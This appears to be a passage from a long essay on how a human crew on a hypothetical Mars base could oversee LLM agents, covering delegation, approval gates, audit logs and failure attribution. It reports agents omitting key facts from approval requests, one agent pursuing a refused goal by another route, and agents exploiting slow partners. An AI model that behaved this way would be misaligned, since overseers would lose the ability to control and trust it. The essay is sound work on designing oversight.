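The rule existed because the support team was not meant to be part of the crew's world. On a real base, the same arrangement would be dangerous. If the life-support team had to ask maintenance about Ring B through Earth, even at this delay the ring would lose 4 kilopascals before maintenance saw the question. A hub on the base would avoid most of that delay, but a busy person there could still take several minutes to read and forward a message.

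*Communication quality in extreme environments affects performance of astronauts* (Hagemann, Watermann and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of teamwork under these conditions during the mission. In each of three runs, two people from each of the three groups had to solve nine linked riddles about a murder, passing on their answers as clues. A run took about 100 minutes, of which 60 were spent waiting for messages. On average, the groups solved 6.7 of the nine riddles.

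Participants' ratings of how well information flowed correlated with the number of riddles their group solved (0.79), as did their ratings of how clear the objectives were (0.74). Both correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the 18 participants produced only three group scores and may have rated communication more favourably after a run that went well. The experiment also had no run without the delay or with a direct channel, so it cannot show how much harm either restriction did.

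### When half a message is worse than none

Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on LLM agents, with more than 29,000 runs on three language models. The 100 tasks included finding information on websites and repairing software. The researchers interfered with a message at one of three points: a request for work, an observation returned by a tool, or the handoff of finished evidence to the agent that would check it or make a decision. Of the 15,882 runs in the main experiment where the interference succeeded, 80% failed.

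That rate partly reflects a strict definition of success. On some tasks, the team had to deliver both its answer and the evidence for it, so a correct answer without the evidence counted as a failure. This standard is reasonable for accountable decisions, because no one can later explain a decision whose evidence never arrived.

The faults differed greatly in how easy they were to notice. The table shows how often failed runs had continued with no immediate warning after a fault at the evidence handoff.

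| Fault | What the receiving agent got | Failures without an immediate warning |
|---|---|---|
| Message not delivered | Nothing | 0% |
| Deadline missed | Nothing in time | 0% |
| Old message replayed | Out-of-date information | 10% |
| Content corrupted | A readable message with wrong information | 26% |
| Content incomplete | A readable message with parts missing | 76% |

Software can detect a missing message more easily than a partial one, which may look complete. The agent controlling the hatch would detect that the report from Ring B had never arrived, but it might close the hatch if the report arrived without the line saying that a technician is still inside.

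### When does a second path help?

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of connecting the agents. In the first, a planner sent work to a worker, whose evidence went to a verifier and then to an agent that made the decision. In the second, a supervisor delegated to the worker and judged the evidence that came back. The third was the first chain plus a direct link that carried the worker's evidence to the decider. They call this third structure "flat", but it still has a planner and a verifier, so the experiment tests a bypass more than equality among agents.

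Teams with the bypass succeeded in 53% of the disturbed runs, compared with about 3% for each of the others. Nearly all of this advantage came from runs with faults at the evidence handoff. When the worker's evidence disappeared there, adding the bypass to the chain raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When the request or the observation disappeared, the gain was less than one point.

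The bypass splits from the other path after the worker has produced the evidence, so it can't make up for an earlier failure. If the handoff to the verifier fails, a good copy still reaches the decider, but if the worker never received the request, there is no evidence to send along either path. Similarly, a direct link from maintenance to the hatch controller helps if Operations fails to forward the location of the crack, but not if the rover's picture of the crack never reached maintenance.

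An agent that loses an observation can sometimes recover by fetching the data again, even where a second path can't help. In 110 runs on one set of website tasks where agents had lost an observation, 82 later received a new table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that received no new table all failed.

The study also comes close to the comparison that *Agent Mars* lacks, between changing the organisation and changing the agents. It used 1,408 disturbed cases with known results for every model and every structure. Adding the bypass or replacing the supervisor with it rescued 19 to 27% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued 0.2 to 4.5%.

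This supports the claim that organisation can matter more than skill, but only for one kind of failure. The researchers disturbed the main path and left the bypass intact, which made the bypass look as useful as possible, since no model can read evidence that never reaches it. The three models were also fairly similar, and none was among the strongest available. A stronger agent might have noticed that evidence was missing and asked for it again, if the workflow had allowed it.

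A bypass also leaves the less visible faults in place. Of the failures that remained with a bypass, 52% had given no immediate warning, compared with about 18% in the other structures. In a follow-up test, every disturbed run with the bypass succeeded, but in 97% of them an agent had accepted faulty evidence, which a review of outcomes alone would have missed.

Further tests showed that lost messages and bad evidence need different remedies. Resending messages while ignoring duplicates rescued 68% of 106 failures. Checking whether the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetching it again if it wasn't, rescued the other 32%. Fetching it again worked only if some path could still deliver it intact. In one test, it rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first handoff, and none when the fault also affected the new copy. If the original reading is wrong, fetching another copy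 won't correct it, so the hatch controller needs a fresh reading, preferably from a different sensor.

### Few channels or many?

Connecting n people or agents directly to one another requires n(n − 1) one-way channels, while sending every message through one member, the hub, requires 2(n − 1). For the twelve people designing the well, a hub reduces the number of channels from 132 to 22. An investigator then has fewer channels to search for a message that influenced a decision, and the hub sees conflicts between teams early.

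Fewer messages also save money and time. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), teams of agents that coordinated through a shared, changing plan sent about 20 messages per task, compared with 31 for teams with a leader and 35 for teams in which everyone could coordinate freely. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) found that extra rounds of discussion soon stopped helping but kept adding delay and cost. The shared plan resembles the procedure display in NASA's experiment, which also let people talk less by showing them what the others were doing.

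The price is a loss of redundancy. Suppose each link loses 5% of its messages, independently of the others.

| Route | Chance that the message doesn't arrive |
|---|---|
| Direct | 5% |
| Through the hub | 9.75% |
| Both at once | 0.5% |

On the base, a sender could repair most of these losses by resending any message that is not quickly acknowledged. Between planets, this is much slower. With a one-way delay of 22 minutes, a sender on Mars would wait 44 minutes before noticing that an acknowledgement was missing, and the second attempt would reach Earth 44 minutes after the first should have. Sending two copies by separate routes at the start would be far quicker, but bandwidth is limited, so the crew would have to reserve this for urgent messages.

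A base can ease this trade-off by keeping a second path ready but using it only when a check fails. Zhou and colleagues tried this with their evidence checks. In undisturbed runs, fetching evidence again only after a failed check used 13 to 15% fewer requests than fetching all evidence twice, without lowering the success rate.

It also helps to treat orders and evidence differently. Sending orders through two channels can produce conflicting commands about a hatch, so there are good reasons to restrict the channels for orders. Evidence such as a pressure reading can benefit from a second channel because the receiver can compare the copies. For Ring B, I would send the leak's location from maintenance to life support and Operations at the same time, log both messages, and let only one owner give the order to close the hatch. Experts would then not have to wait for the hub to pass on information,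 and the hub would still receive it.

### Would software agents react as people do?

Some of the findings about people depend only on timing, so they should apply to any agent. A program on Earth can't save Ring B faster than a person on Earth, because its commands take just as long to arrive.

Other findings depend on human memory and attention. While the astronauts in NASA's experiment waited for replies, they struggled to remember what they had said. An LLM agent keeps its conversation as text and can stop work until the reply arrives, so it may gain much less from the tools that helped the astronauts. Findings about collective attention may not apply directly to agents either. Software can wake the right agent and show it the original question, but the agent may still be working from old information. For a team of agents, sharing the same up-to-date record may matter more than collective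 attention.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 language models and found that they often ignored the time between messages when deciding whether to use a tool. As a result, they relied too much on old information or fetched it again unnecessarily. During the leak, a 40-minute-old pressure reading would be wrong by 8 kilopascals. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. The results changed when the researchers told them the time left at every turn instead of only the total at the start. The router on a base should therefore send agents the age of each reading and the time left for the decision.

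Missing details in a message may also be more dangerous when the recipient is software rather than a person. A person who receives an unclear instruction can ask what it means, although Frank and colleagues expected a long delay to discourage asking. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an LLM agent may invent the missing details. An instruction such as "close the valve" should therefore name the valve, and the receiving program should reject it if the name is missing.

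Delay can change how agents treat each other. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), agents played a repeated game in which each could gain by contributing less than its partner. As the delay grew, agents began to exploit partners that were slow to respond, without being told to. At very long delays, cycles of exploitation became less common and cooperation partly recovered. A game is a poor model of a crew with a common goal, but agents on a base would also compete for power and spare parts. The crew should fix a rover's minimum share of power in advance, so that it doesn't lose that share because a slow link made it the last to reply.

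## How can a human crew keep authority over its agents?

When Earth is too far away to make a decision, it has to be made on the base. In Wang's simulation, a language model labelled "Commander" often makes it. Like a human commander, the model can consider both sides of the argument over the hatch in Ring B, choose, send the order down the chain and give its reasons. But if the technician dies, an inquiry can't punish the model as it could an officer, because the model has no career or freedom to lose.

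A human therefore has to authorise an agent's role. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) builds this requirement into its access rules. An agent may use a resource only if an unbroken chain of delegation leads back to a human who is allowed to use it, and software outside the model checks the chain at each request. Under this rule, an agent labelled "Commander" could not open a valve if no human had authorised the agent.

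### A false alarm without Mission Control

In October 2026, Lopez-Francos and colleagues, from NASA's Ames Research Center and partner institutions, described a system in which agents do much of the investigating and the crew makes the decisions. Their main case is adapted from a false ammonia alarm on the International Space Station in January 2015, which controllers traced to a faulty data unit.

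That alarm began when readings from a cooling loop inside the station showed a jump in the amount of fluid in its reservoir and a pressure rise of about 5 kilopascals, according to NASASpaceflight's *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (2015). Ammonia leaking in from the outer cooling system could have caused both changes. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) records the alarm at 3:58 a.m. Houston time. At 2:05 p.m. (collectSPACE, 2015), two astronauts in masks went back into the American segment and sampled the air. The false alarm had closed half the station for about ten hours, even with Mission Control working on it in real time.

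Lopez-Francos and colleagues move the alarm to a ship on its way to Mars. Fixed safety logic, approved in advance, first isolates the affected ventilation without involving the crew or a language model. The orchestrator, an LLM agent that coordinates the other parts of the system, then tells the crew to go to a safe area and confirm that everyone is out. It also asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or odd noises before leaving. The system stores the crew's own words next to its structured version, so a person can check whether the system misunderstood them.

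A separate diagnostic program ranks three explanations: a real leak, a false reading and some other cooling fault. If nobody noticed anything, a real leak becomes less likely, but the ventilation stays isolated because wrongly ruling out a leak could kill someone.

The next evidence has to come from inside the closed module, where sending a person would be dangerous. The orchestrator sends a free-flying robot with a camera, a heat sensor and an ammonia detector. It tells the robot where to look, what to measure, what counts as success or failure and when to give up. The robot finds no ammonia, and a check shows that the data unit is faulty. A false reading is now the leading explanation.

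The crew then decides whether to restart the data unit. If they approve, a fixed program runs a validated procedure and the alarm clears. The orchestrator is still not allowed to declare the module safe. Because the restart acted on the equipment that had raised the alarm, the cleared alarm is weak evidence about the air. The robot also sampled only one place. The design therefore requires an independent measurement of the cabin air and the crew's confirmation before the module returns to use.

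### Gathering information and changing the vehicle

The robot's inspection is what Lopez-Francos and colleagues call an epistemic action, which gathers information. The restart is an operational action, which changes the vehicle or commits the crew to something consequential. The design lets the orchestrator choose epistemic actions from a fixed catalogue. Operational actions need the crew's authorisation and run through a fixed program, except for safety responses that people have approved in advance.

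Some actions both gather information and change the base. On Ring B, photographing the outer wall only gathers information, and closing the hatch changes the base. But maintenance might also ask to pump extra air into the ring to make the leak easier to find, which would use up air and could widen the crack. It therefore seems safer to sort actions by their effects than by their purpose. The Ames design offers some protection because every request, whether for information or for a change to the base, passes through a separate software layer that checks permissions, operating limits and whether a person must confirm. In the demonstration, this check ruled out sending a crew member into the module.

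The orchestrator may not perform that check on itself. Suppose a tired astronaut says "fine, get the restart ready" and the orchestrator takes this as approval to restart. If it also checked its own authority, it would repeat the misunderstanding and pass the check. A malicious instruction hidden in a document could mislead it in the same way. A separate program can instead look for a recorded authorisation of that particular action. The orchestrator also doesn't keep the official record of the vehicle's state or set the confidence in a diagnosis. Otherwise it could propose an action, supply the evidence for it and decide that the evidence was sufficient.

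In one demonstration, Lopez-Francos and colleagues showed that the parts work together from alarm to final check. A small wheeled robot, standing in for the free-flyer, drove to a mock equipment rack and took a real photograph, but the spacecraft data and the ammonia reading were simulated. The researchers acknowledge that they measured no gain in diagnosis or in the crew's performance. A crew would most need the system when evidence is missing, delayed or conflicting, and the researchers have not yet tested it under those conditions.

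### When agents delegate to other agents

The Ames orchestrator is one step from the crew, but a larger base might have longer chains of delegation. The commander might ask an orchestrator to find the leak, the orchestrator might pass the job to a maintenance agent, and that agent might instruct a rover agent. If the rover then pulls off a panel that was holding the crack shut, the commander will not have ordered it and may not have known that a rover was involved.

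*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how accountability weakens along such a chain. The person at the start can't reasonably audit an agent several steps away, and may have to rely on each agent's report about the next. Obedience makes this worse, because each agent has a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that it follows without much scrutiny. "Find the leak" can become "inspect the wall" and then "remove the panel", with each agent treating the new wording as an ordinary request. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request that is permitted but doesn't fit the situation.

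Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, offers a formula for dividing accountability along the chain. Write αⱼ for the fraction of its authority that each member passes to agent j, the next in line. Agent j's share is then

wⱼ = α₁α₂…αⱼ(1 − αⱼ₊₁),

which is the authority that reached it multiplied by the fraction it kept. The last agent keeps everything that reached it. Suppose the commander passes on 80% of the authority, and the orchestrator and the maintenance agent each pass on half of what they receive. The orchestrator's share is 40%, and the maintenance and rover agents have 20% each. Sun states that the agents' shares always add up to one, but here they add up to 80%. The missing 20% is what the commander kept.

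Sun has not yet tested the framework in experiments. Under its formula, a base commander who delegated everything would bear no accountability. Tomašev and colleagues instead hold that whoever accepts a task answers for all of it, even if a subcontractor is at fault. Their rule fits command better because it gives a commander a reason to be careful about what to delegate.

They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or halt and ask the human for renewed authority.

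The first rule makes most sense in a market, where an agent can post a bond and forfeit it after a failure. A rover agent on Mars has nothing useful to forfeit, so someone such as the rover's human operator would have to accept liability, and would need enough control over the later steps to avoid becoming a scapegoat. The second rule suits software better but slows the work. If every agent halted before passing on a task, the search for the leak would keep stopping while the pressure fell. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions. The rover agent could then photograph the wall freely but would have to halt before touching the panel.

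### Permissions with limits

A commander can also limit a permission when granting it. Ibrahim and Li define several kinds of limited delegation, which a crew could combine.

| Kind of delegation | What it limits | Example on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped | The actions or equipment | The maintenance agent may run the cameras in Ring B but not its valves |
| Conditional | The circumstances | The life-support agent may reroute air only while the neighbouring ring holds pressure |
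| Temporal | The period | An agent may operate the airlock for one two-hour spacewalk |
| Depth-limited | The number of times agents may pass it on | The maintenance agent may hand the inspection to the rover agent, which may hand it to no one |
| Multi-approver | How many people must agree | Two of the four crew members must approve reopening Ring B |

The last row could fail in a small crew. While the two people in orbit were out of contact, both people on the surface would have to approve, so the ring would stay shut if one of them were unconscious. The crew should write a fallback rule for this before anyone is hurt.

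Loss of contact also affects the other kinds. In Ibrahim and Li's design, a central service checks each request against the current permissions, so an agent loses its authority as soon as a condition fails or the permission expires. A rover behind a ridge can't reach that service, so it would have to carry a narrow, short-lived permission, which the commander couldn't withdraw until the link returned. There also has to be a safe way to handle permissions that expire during a task. If an agent's authority over the airlock lapsed while an astronaut was between the doors, the software would need a rule for whether to finish the cycle or wait for a person.

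### What is the crew's approval worth?

All these limits depend at some point on a person's approval, which may not be a real check on the agent. Davidovic (2026) makes this argument in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* about military agents that combine sensor data and help to choose targets. Such an agent decides when to consult a human, and even if its instructions state when it must ask, a language model interprets them. The agent also selects and combines the evidence that the person uses to make the final decision.

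Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. Likewise, an agent could show the commander that pressure is falling in Ring B but not that the technician is still inside. The commander would approve the closure and bear the blame, though the outcome depended on the agent's omission. For Davidovic, human judgement counts only if it helps explain what happened.

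The argument is conceptual, and there are limited data on when agents ask humans for input. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent can recognize its own uncertainty to some degree. But the company warns that it may not stop at the right moments. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval.

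If an agent asks permission for every action, people stop reading the requests. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also tested how people respond to dangerous ones. It showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic, model-based check blocked 89% of the same commands.

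The humans caught only six commands that the check had missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A crew would have far more at stake, but it would also be tired. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them. Some rejections were surely matters of taste, but people seem to think harder about a whole plan than about one command in a long series.

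Better approval prompts also help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people twelve requests each from an office agent. In one scenario, the user had said that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file without mentioning that it had copied raw invoices into that file. On a Mars base, a request to "open valve 4" could look just as harmless if the prompt left out that the ring behind the valve was leaking.

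| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

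Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging that information could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A crew member can take half a minute to judge a request during the leak in Ring B, which loses only about 0.1 kilopascals in that time. But Parisi and colleagues' cooling failure, described earlier, would leave a crew with about 30 alarms. If each alarm led to a request that took 33 seconds to judge, one person would need more than 16 minutes to handle them all.

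### Approval points the agent can't move

A program outside the model can address part of Davidovic's objection by blocking every operational action until it finds the crew's authorisation. The agent then no longer decides whether to ask. The Ames design works this way, and Davidovic also recommends some controls that no language model interprets.

The program can reduce the number of requests the crew must review by sorting them first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first refuses any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on how much damage an action could do and whether someone can undo it. A base might forbid opening both airlock doors at once, allow an agent to restart a camera, and require the crew's approval before anyone reopens a ring.

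The crew can approve actions in advance for situations that leave no time to ask. In the ammonia case, the ventilation closes first, and the crew then decides whether to reverse the closure. Lopez-Francos and colleagues also let other reversible actions run automatically within verified limits, but only when no crew is aboard and people have authorised them beforehand. When a crew is aboard, consequential actions still need its consent.

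Advance approval works only if people decide beforehand what to allow and what to block. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day that included seven actions nobody had requested. Those who judged every action as it came blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Those who first wrote standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me" and usually said yes when asked. A few of the unrequested actions were fairly innocent, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Still, a crew that marked everything "ask" before the mission would have to answer the same queue of requests during an emergency.

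The reply leaves the prosecutor's problem largely unsolved. A fixed gate guarantees that the crew is asked, but the agent may still choose what information accompanies the question. In the Ames design, separate programs hold the evidence and rank the explanations, which helps, but the orchestrator still writes the account that the crew hears. For the most dangerous actions, a program could fill in the request from a fixed list of facts, though it would omit any that nobody thought to include. For example, a request to close a hatch would always show who is inside, the current pressure and the age of each reading.

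Whether an action is reversible also depends on the circumstances. Closing a vent is easy to undo unless someone is asleep behind it and the alarm that should wake them has failed. Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces such combinations, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the rate of harmful effects for one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. This is a large improvement, but the remaining rate is still too high for controlling an airlock.

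An agent may also try another way to do what it was refused. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, had refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on with a different approach and was unsure whether it still respected the limit. A crew member who refuses to let an agent cut the air to Ring B wants to forbid that result, whichever valve or fan the agent would use, so the gate would have to recognise every way of producing it.

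Approving actions in advance also moves authority to whoever writes the lists of approved actions, who may be engineers on Earth years before the emergency. Davidovic doubts that decisions made so early can count as human judgement about the outcome. This doubt is stronger for broad instructions that an agent has to interpret, such as "keep the crew safe", than for simple rules. If someone adopts a rule to close the vents when a toxic-air alarm sounds, that choice explains why the vents close.

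Finally, the crew must stay able to judge what it approves. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who hand over routine work lose the skill to step in when something unusual happens. They suggest sometimes giving people tasks that an agent could do. On a base, the crew might trace an occasional false alarm by hand, though with only two people on the surface, this would take time from other work.

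## Can a log show who caused a failure?

If the crew approves an agent's plan and it goes wrong, finding the step that caused the failure may not show who must answer for it. Suppose a dust storm is approaching a solar-powered base with 280 kilowatt-hours in its battery. The base draws 10 kilowatts with everything running and 4 with only life support and communications.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
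| 1 | Operations asks for a power plan for the storm |
| 2 | The forecasting agent misreads the dust data and predicts a 20-hour storm, when the right answer is 60 hours |
| 3 | It sends the forecast to a planning agent |
| 4 | The planning agent proposes running everything at full power |
| 5 | The power lead accepts the forecast and the plan without checking either |
| 6 | The storm arrives and the solar panels stop producing power |
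| 7 | Five hours in, the battery controller reviews the load and keeps to the plan |
| 8 | Ten hours in, a new forecast reveals the mistake, and the power lead switches off everything except life support and communications |
| 9 | The battery runs out, five hours before the storm ends |

A log of these steps could show who did what. It might also show who caused the blackout, depending on what the log contains and what "caused" means.

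### What the record must contain

| The record should show | Example for step 5 |
|---|---|
| Who acted | The power lead, as identified by the router and not just by a name typed in the message |
| Under whose authority | The rule that lets the power lead decide which systems run during a storm |
| On what evidence | The forecast, the dust readings behind it, and which of these the power lead opened |
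| What was rejected | A low-power plan that the planning agent considered and dropped |
| What was missing | A dust sensor that returned no reading, as opposed to one that measured clear air |

*KYA* (2026) describes a design for such a log. It stores the prompts agents received, their responses, the exact tool calls and results, the messages that delegated work, and people's approval decisions. Many logs record only the agents' outputs. An investigator with one of these logs couldn't tell whether the power lead had ignored the dust readings or never received them. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues examined 184 failures recorded in output-only logs and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them.

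The log should include rejected options because they show that an alternative existed and who turned it down. It should also keep any message the router blocked, since that message may have been a warning.

The Ames system described earlier distinguishes a failed measurement from one that found nothing. A case in *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this distinction matters. A coding agent tried to move into a project folder, but the command failed without any output. The agent took the lack of output to mean success and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared 21 steps later.

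The record also has to preserve what each person or agent could see at the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence then available. Accepting the forecast unchecked was careless if the power lead had the dust readings at step 5, but it may have been reasonable if the readings were stuck in a queue. A log that replaced the old forecast with the corrected one at step 8 would make the power lead look more careless than they were.

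For the same reason, each entry should list the earlier entries it drew on. Suppose a second agent had confirmed the 20-hour forecast. If the log showed that both forecasts relied on the same misread data, an investigator would know that the confirmation added very little evidence.

### Can anyone rewrite it?

An append-only log stops the software from rewriting entries, but someone with enough access might still edit the file itself, so designers add a way to detect this. In the version described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), each entry carries a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the hash before it:

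hₖ = H(eₖ, hₖ₋₁),

where eₖ is entry k and H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 5 afterwards, its hash no longer matches its contents, and a checking program reports the first mismatch. The idea is old: *KYA* traces it to work published in 1997 and 1998.

Someone who controls the whole log could still change entry 5 and recalculate every hash after it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that if an organisation runs its own append-only log, others still have to trust it. A base could reduce the problem by sending its latest hash to Earth every hour. At 32 bytes, the hash would use almost no bandwidth, and Earth could later detect any change to the entries it covered. During solar conjunction no hash would get through for days, so the ship in orbit should hold copies as well.

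It also matters whether a system records an action before or after taking it. *Janus* (2026) holds back each action until the log contains its record, and ties each approval to the exact action that the person approved. An auditor can later rederive every recorded decision from the log alone, without connecting to the running system, which would suit investigators on Earth. However, *Janus* can't detect an already compromised logging program, and no hash can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

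### Two definitions of the decisive step

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step in a record that caused a failure. Researchers use two main definitions of that step.

Under the first definition, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the task. The investigator imagines correcting step t, keeps everything before it unchanged, and lets later steps follow from the correction. Let S(t) = 1 if the task then succeeds. The decisive step is min{t : S(t) = 1}. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal version of this definition.

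The second is the earliest step after which failure is unavoidable. If some available course of action would still succeed after step t, then R(t) = 1; otherwise, R(t) = 0. The decisive step is then min{t : R(t) = 0}.

In the dust storm, step 2 meets the first definition. With a correct forecast, the base could have run only life support and communications from the start, using 240 of its 280 kilowatt-hours. Correcting step 5 or step 7 would also have saved the base, but step 2 came first.

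The second definition picks a later step. After h hours at full power, the battery holds 280 − 10h kilowatt-hours, and the base needs at least 4(60 − h) for the rest of the storm. It can still get through if

280 − 10h ≥ 4(60 − h),

which means that h is at most 6 hours and 40 minutes. At step 7, five hours in, the battery held 230 kilowatt-hours and the base needed 220. At step 8 it held 180 and needed 200. Failure therefore became unavoidable when the battery controller kept to the plan at step 7.

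Chen and colleagues use the second definition but also consider people's duties. If someone has the job of catching an earlier mistake and misses it, their paper places the failure at the step where that happens. If the power lead had to check every forecast and the battery controller only had to follow the approved plan, the decisive step becomes step 5. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite. It excludes later steps that merely pass on an existing error, so the decisive step is step 2.

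| Definition | Decisive step | Who acted there | Who owned the decision about power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction would have saved the task | 2 | Forecasting agent | Power lead |
| Earliest step after which failure was unavoidable | 7 | Battery controller | Power lead |
| The same, but placed where someone failed in a duty to check | 5 | Power lead | Power lead |

People can accept every entry in the log and still reach any of the three answers. The last column stays the same because accountability depends on who had authority over the decision. It could change if, for example, the base's rules had required the power lead to accept every forecast. Whoever wrote those rules would then have to explain them.

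The two definitions also pick out different steps in real logs. Zhao and colleagues marked both steps in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. Half of the runs contained their decisive error by step 7, were unrecoverable by about step 12, and showed the first visible sign of trouble by about step 16. The definitions agreed in 39% of the runs, where the decisive error immediately made the run unrecoverable. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent never recovered, since the researchers could not prove that recovery was impossible.

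Sometimes no single step causes a failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) classed only 17 of 47 coding failures as cliffs, where the chance of success dropped suddenly. In the other 30, it declined over several steps. If a base slowly drained its battery through many small, reasonable decisions, naming one culprit would explain little of the failure.

### How often does software find the step?

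The first test set for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, 58 from a team that people designed and 126 from teams that software assembled. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists how various methods have performed on it. On the 58 runs from the human-designed team, a language model that read the whole log at once named the right agent 48% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing. It named the right step only 5% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

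Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of Who&When. On logs from the human-designed team, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of cases and the right step in 36%. The older Opus 4.8 named the right step in 39%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 logs, so the difference between the two models on steps would be one log.

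The table gives results from 2026 for methods built specially for the task.

| Test set | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, human-designed team (Liao and colleagues' method) | 58 | 74% | 33% |
| Who&When, software-assembled teams (Liao and colleagues' method) | 126 | 67% | 50% |
| TraceElephant, with full records (Chen and colleagues) | 220 | 66% | 30% |
| LongRCA Bench (Zhang and colleagues' method) | 1,140 | 51% | 24% |

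The rows are not strictly comparable, because the models, tasks and definitions differ. The last row is probably the closest to conditions on a base, where a mistake may remain in the record for days. Its logs average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, and a median of 48 steps follow the decisive error. Always naming the role most often at fault in each kind of task would score 40%, so even the 51% is less impressive than it looks. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might do better.

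Fuller records help a great deal. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in identifying the agent responsible fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%. Many cleverer methods bring gains of about the same size, and a base can secure this one by deciding before launch what to store. When the investigating agent could also rerun the system, step accuracy rose only to 33%. All of these scores assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, step accuracy with full records was 26%.

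Computing power may also be scarce on a base. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small specialised network that takes 0.61 seconds per log on the shorter Who&When runs, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest method based on a language model. That speed could help a crew trying to find the faulty step during the storm, though it matters little to an inquiry months later.

### Do people agree on the answer?

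These accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, and the labelers often disagree with each other. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people who read the same log chose the same role in 66% of comparisons and the same step in 40%. In 38% of comparisons, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. Experts then reviewed the disagreements to settle on one answer.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to insist on one answer about which step caused a failure. Three experts marked every step they considered a cause, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of a good strategy. Models that answered several times found many of the steps the experts had marked and gave similar reasons. The paper concludes that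 earlier tests made the models look worse than they are.

This is partly right, because an expert who thinks forecasters should get their forecasts right will pick step 2, while one who thinks decision owners should check them will pick step 5. But some answers are wrong on either view, so the disagreement can't excuse every miss. *Who&When Pro* avoids the problem by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error, so the cause is known. It has 12,326 such failures, though they average fewer than eight steps.

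Agreement among models is weak evidence of what caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) labelled 1,496 failures by asking three leading models to choose the root cause of each, and all three agreed on 766. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so even a unanimous answer could be wrong. An inquiry would do better to ask models for several steps that might have caused the failure, with reasons, and have people check each against the record.

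### From a list to a map

A flat log lists events in the order they happened. On a base, hundreds of entries about the greenhouse and the rovers could separate step 2 from step 5, and the list would not show that one led to the other. A causal graph links each entry to the entries that depended on it. For the storm, it would connect the forecast to the plan, the plan to the power lead's approval, and the approval to the battery controller's decision.

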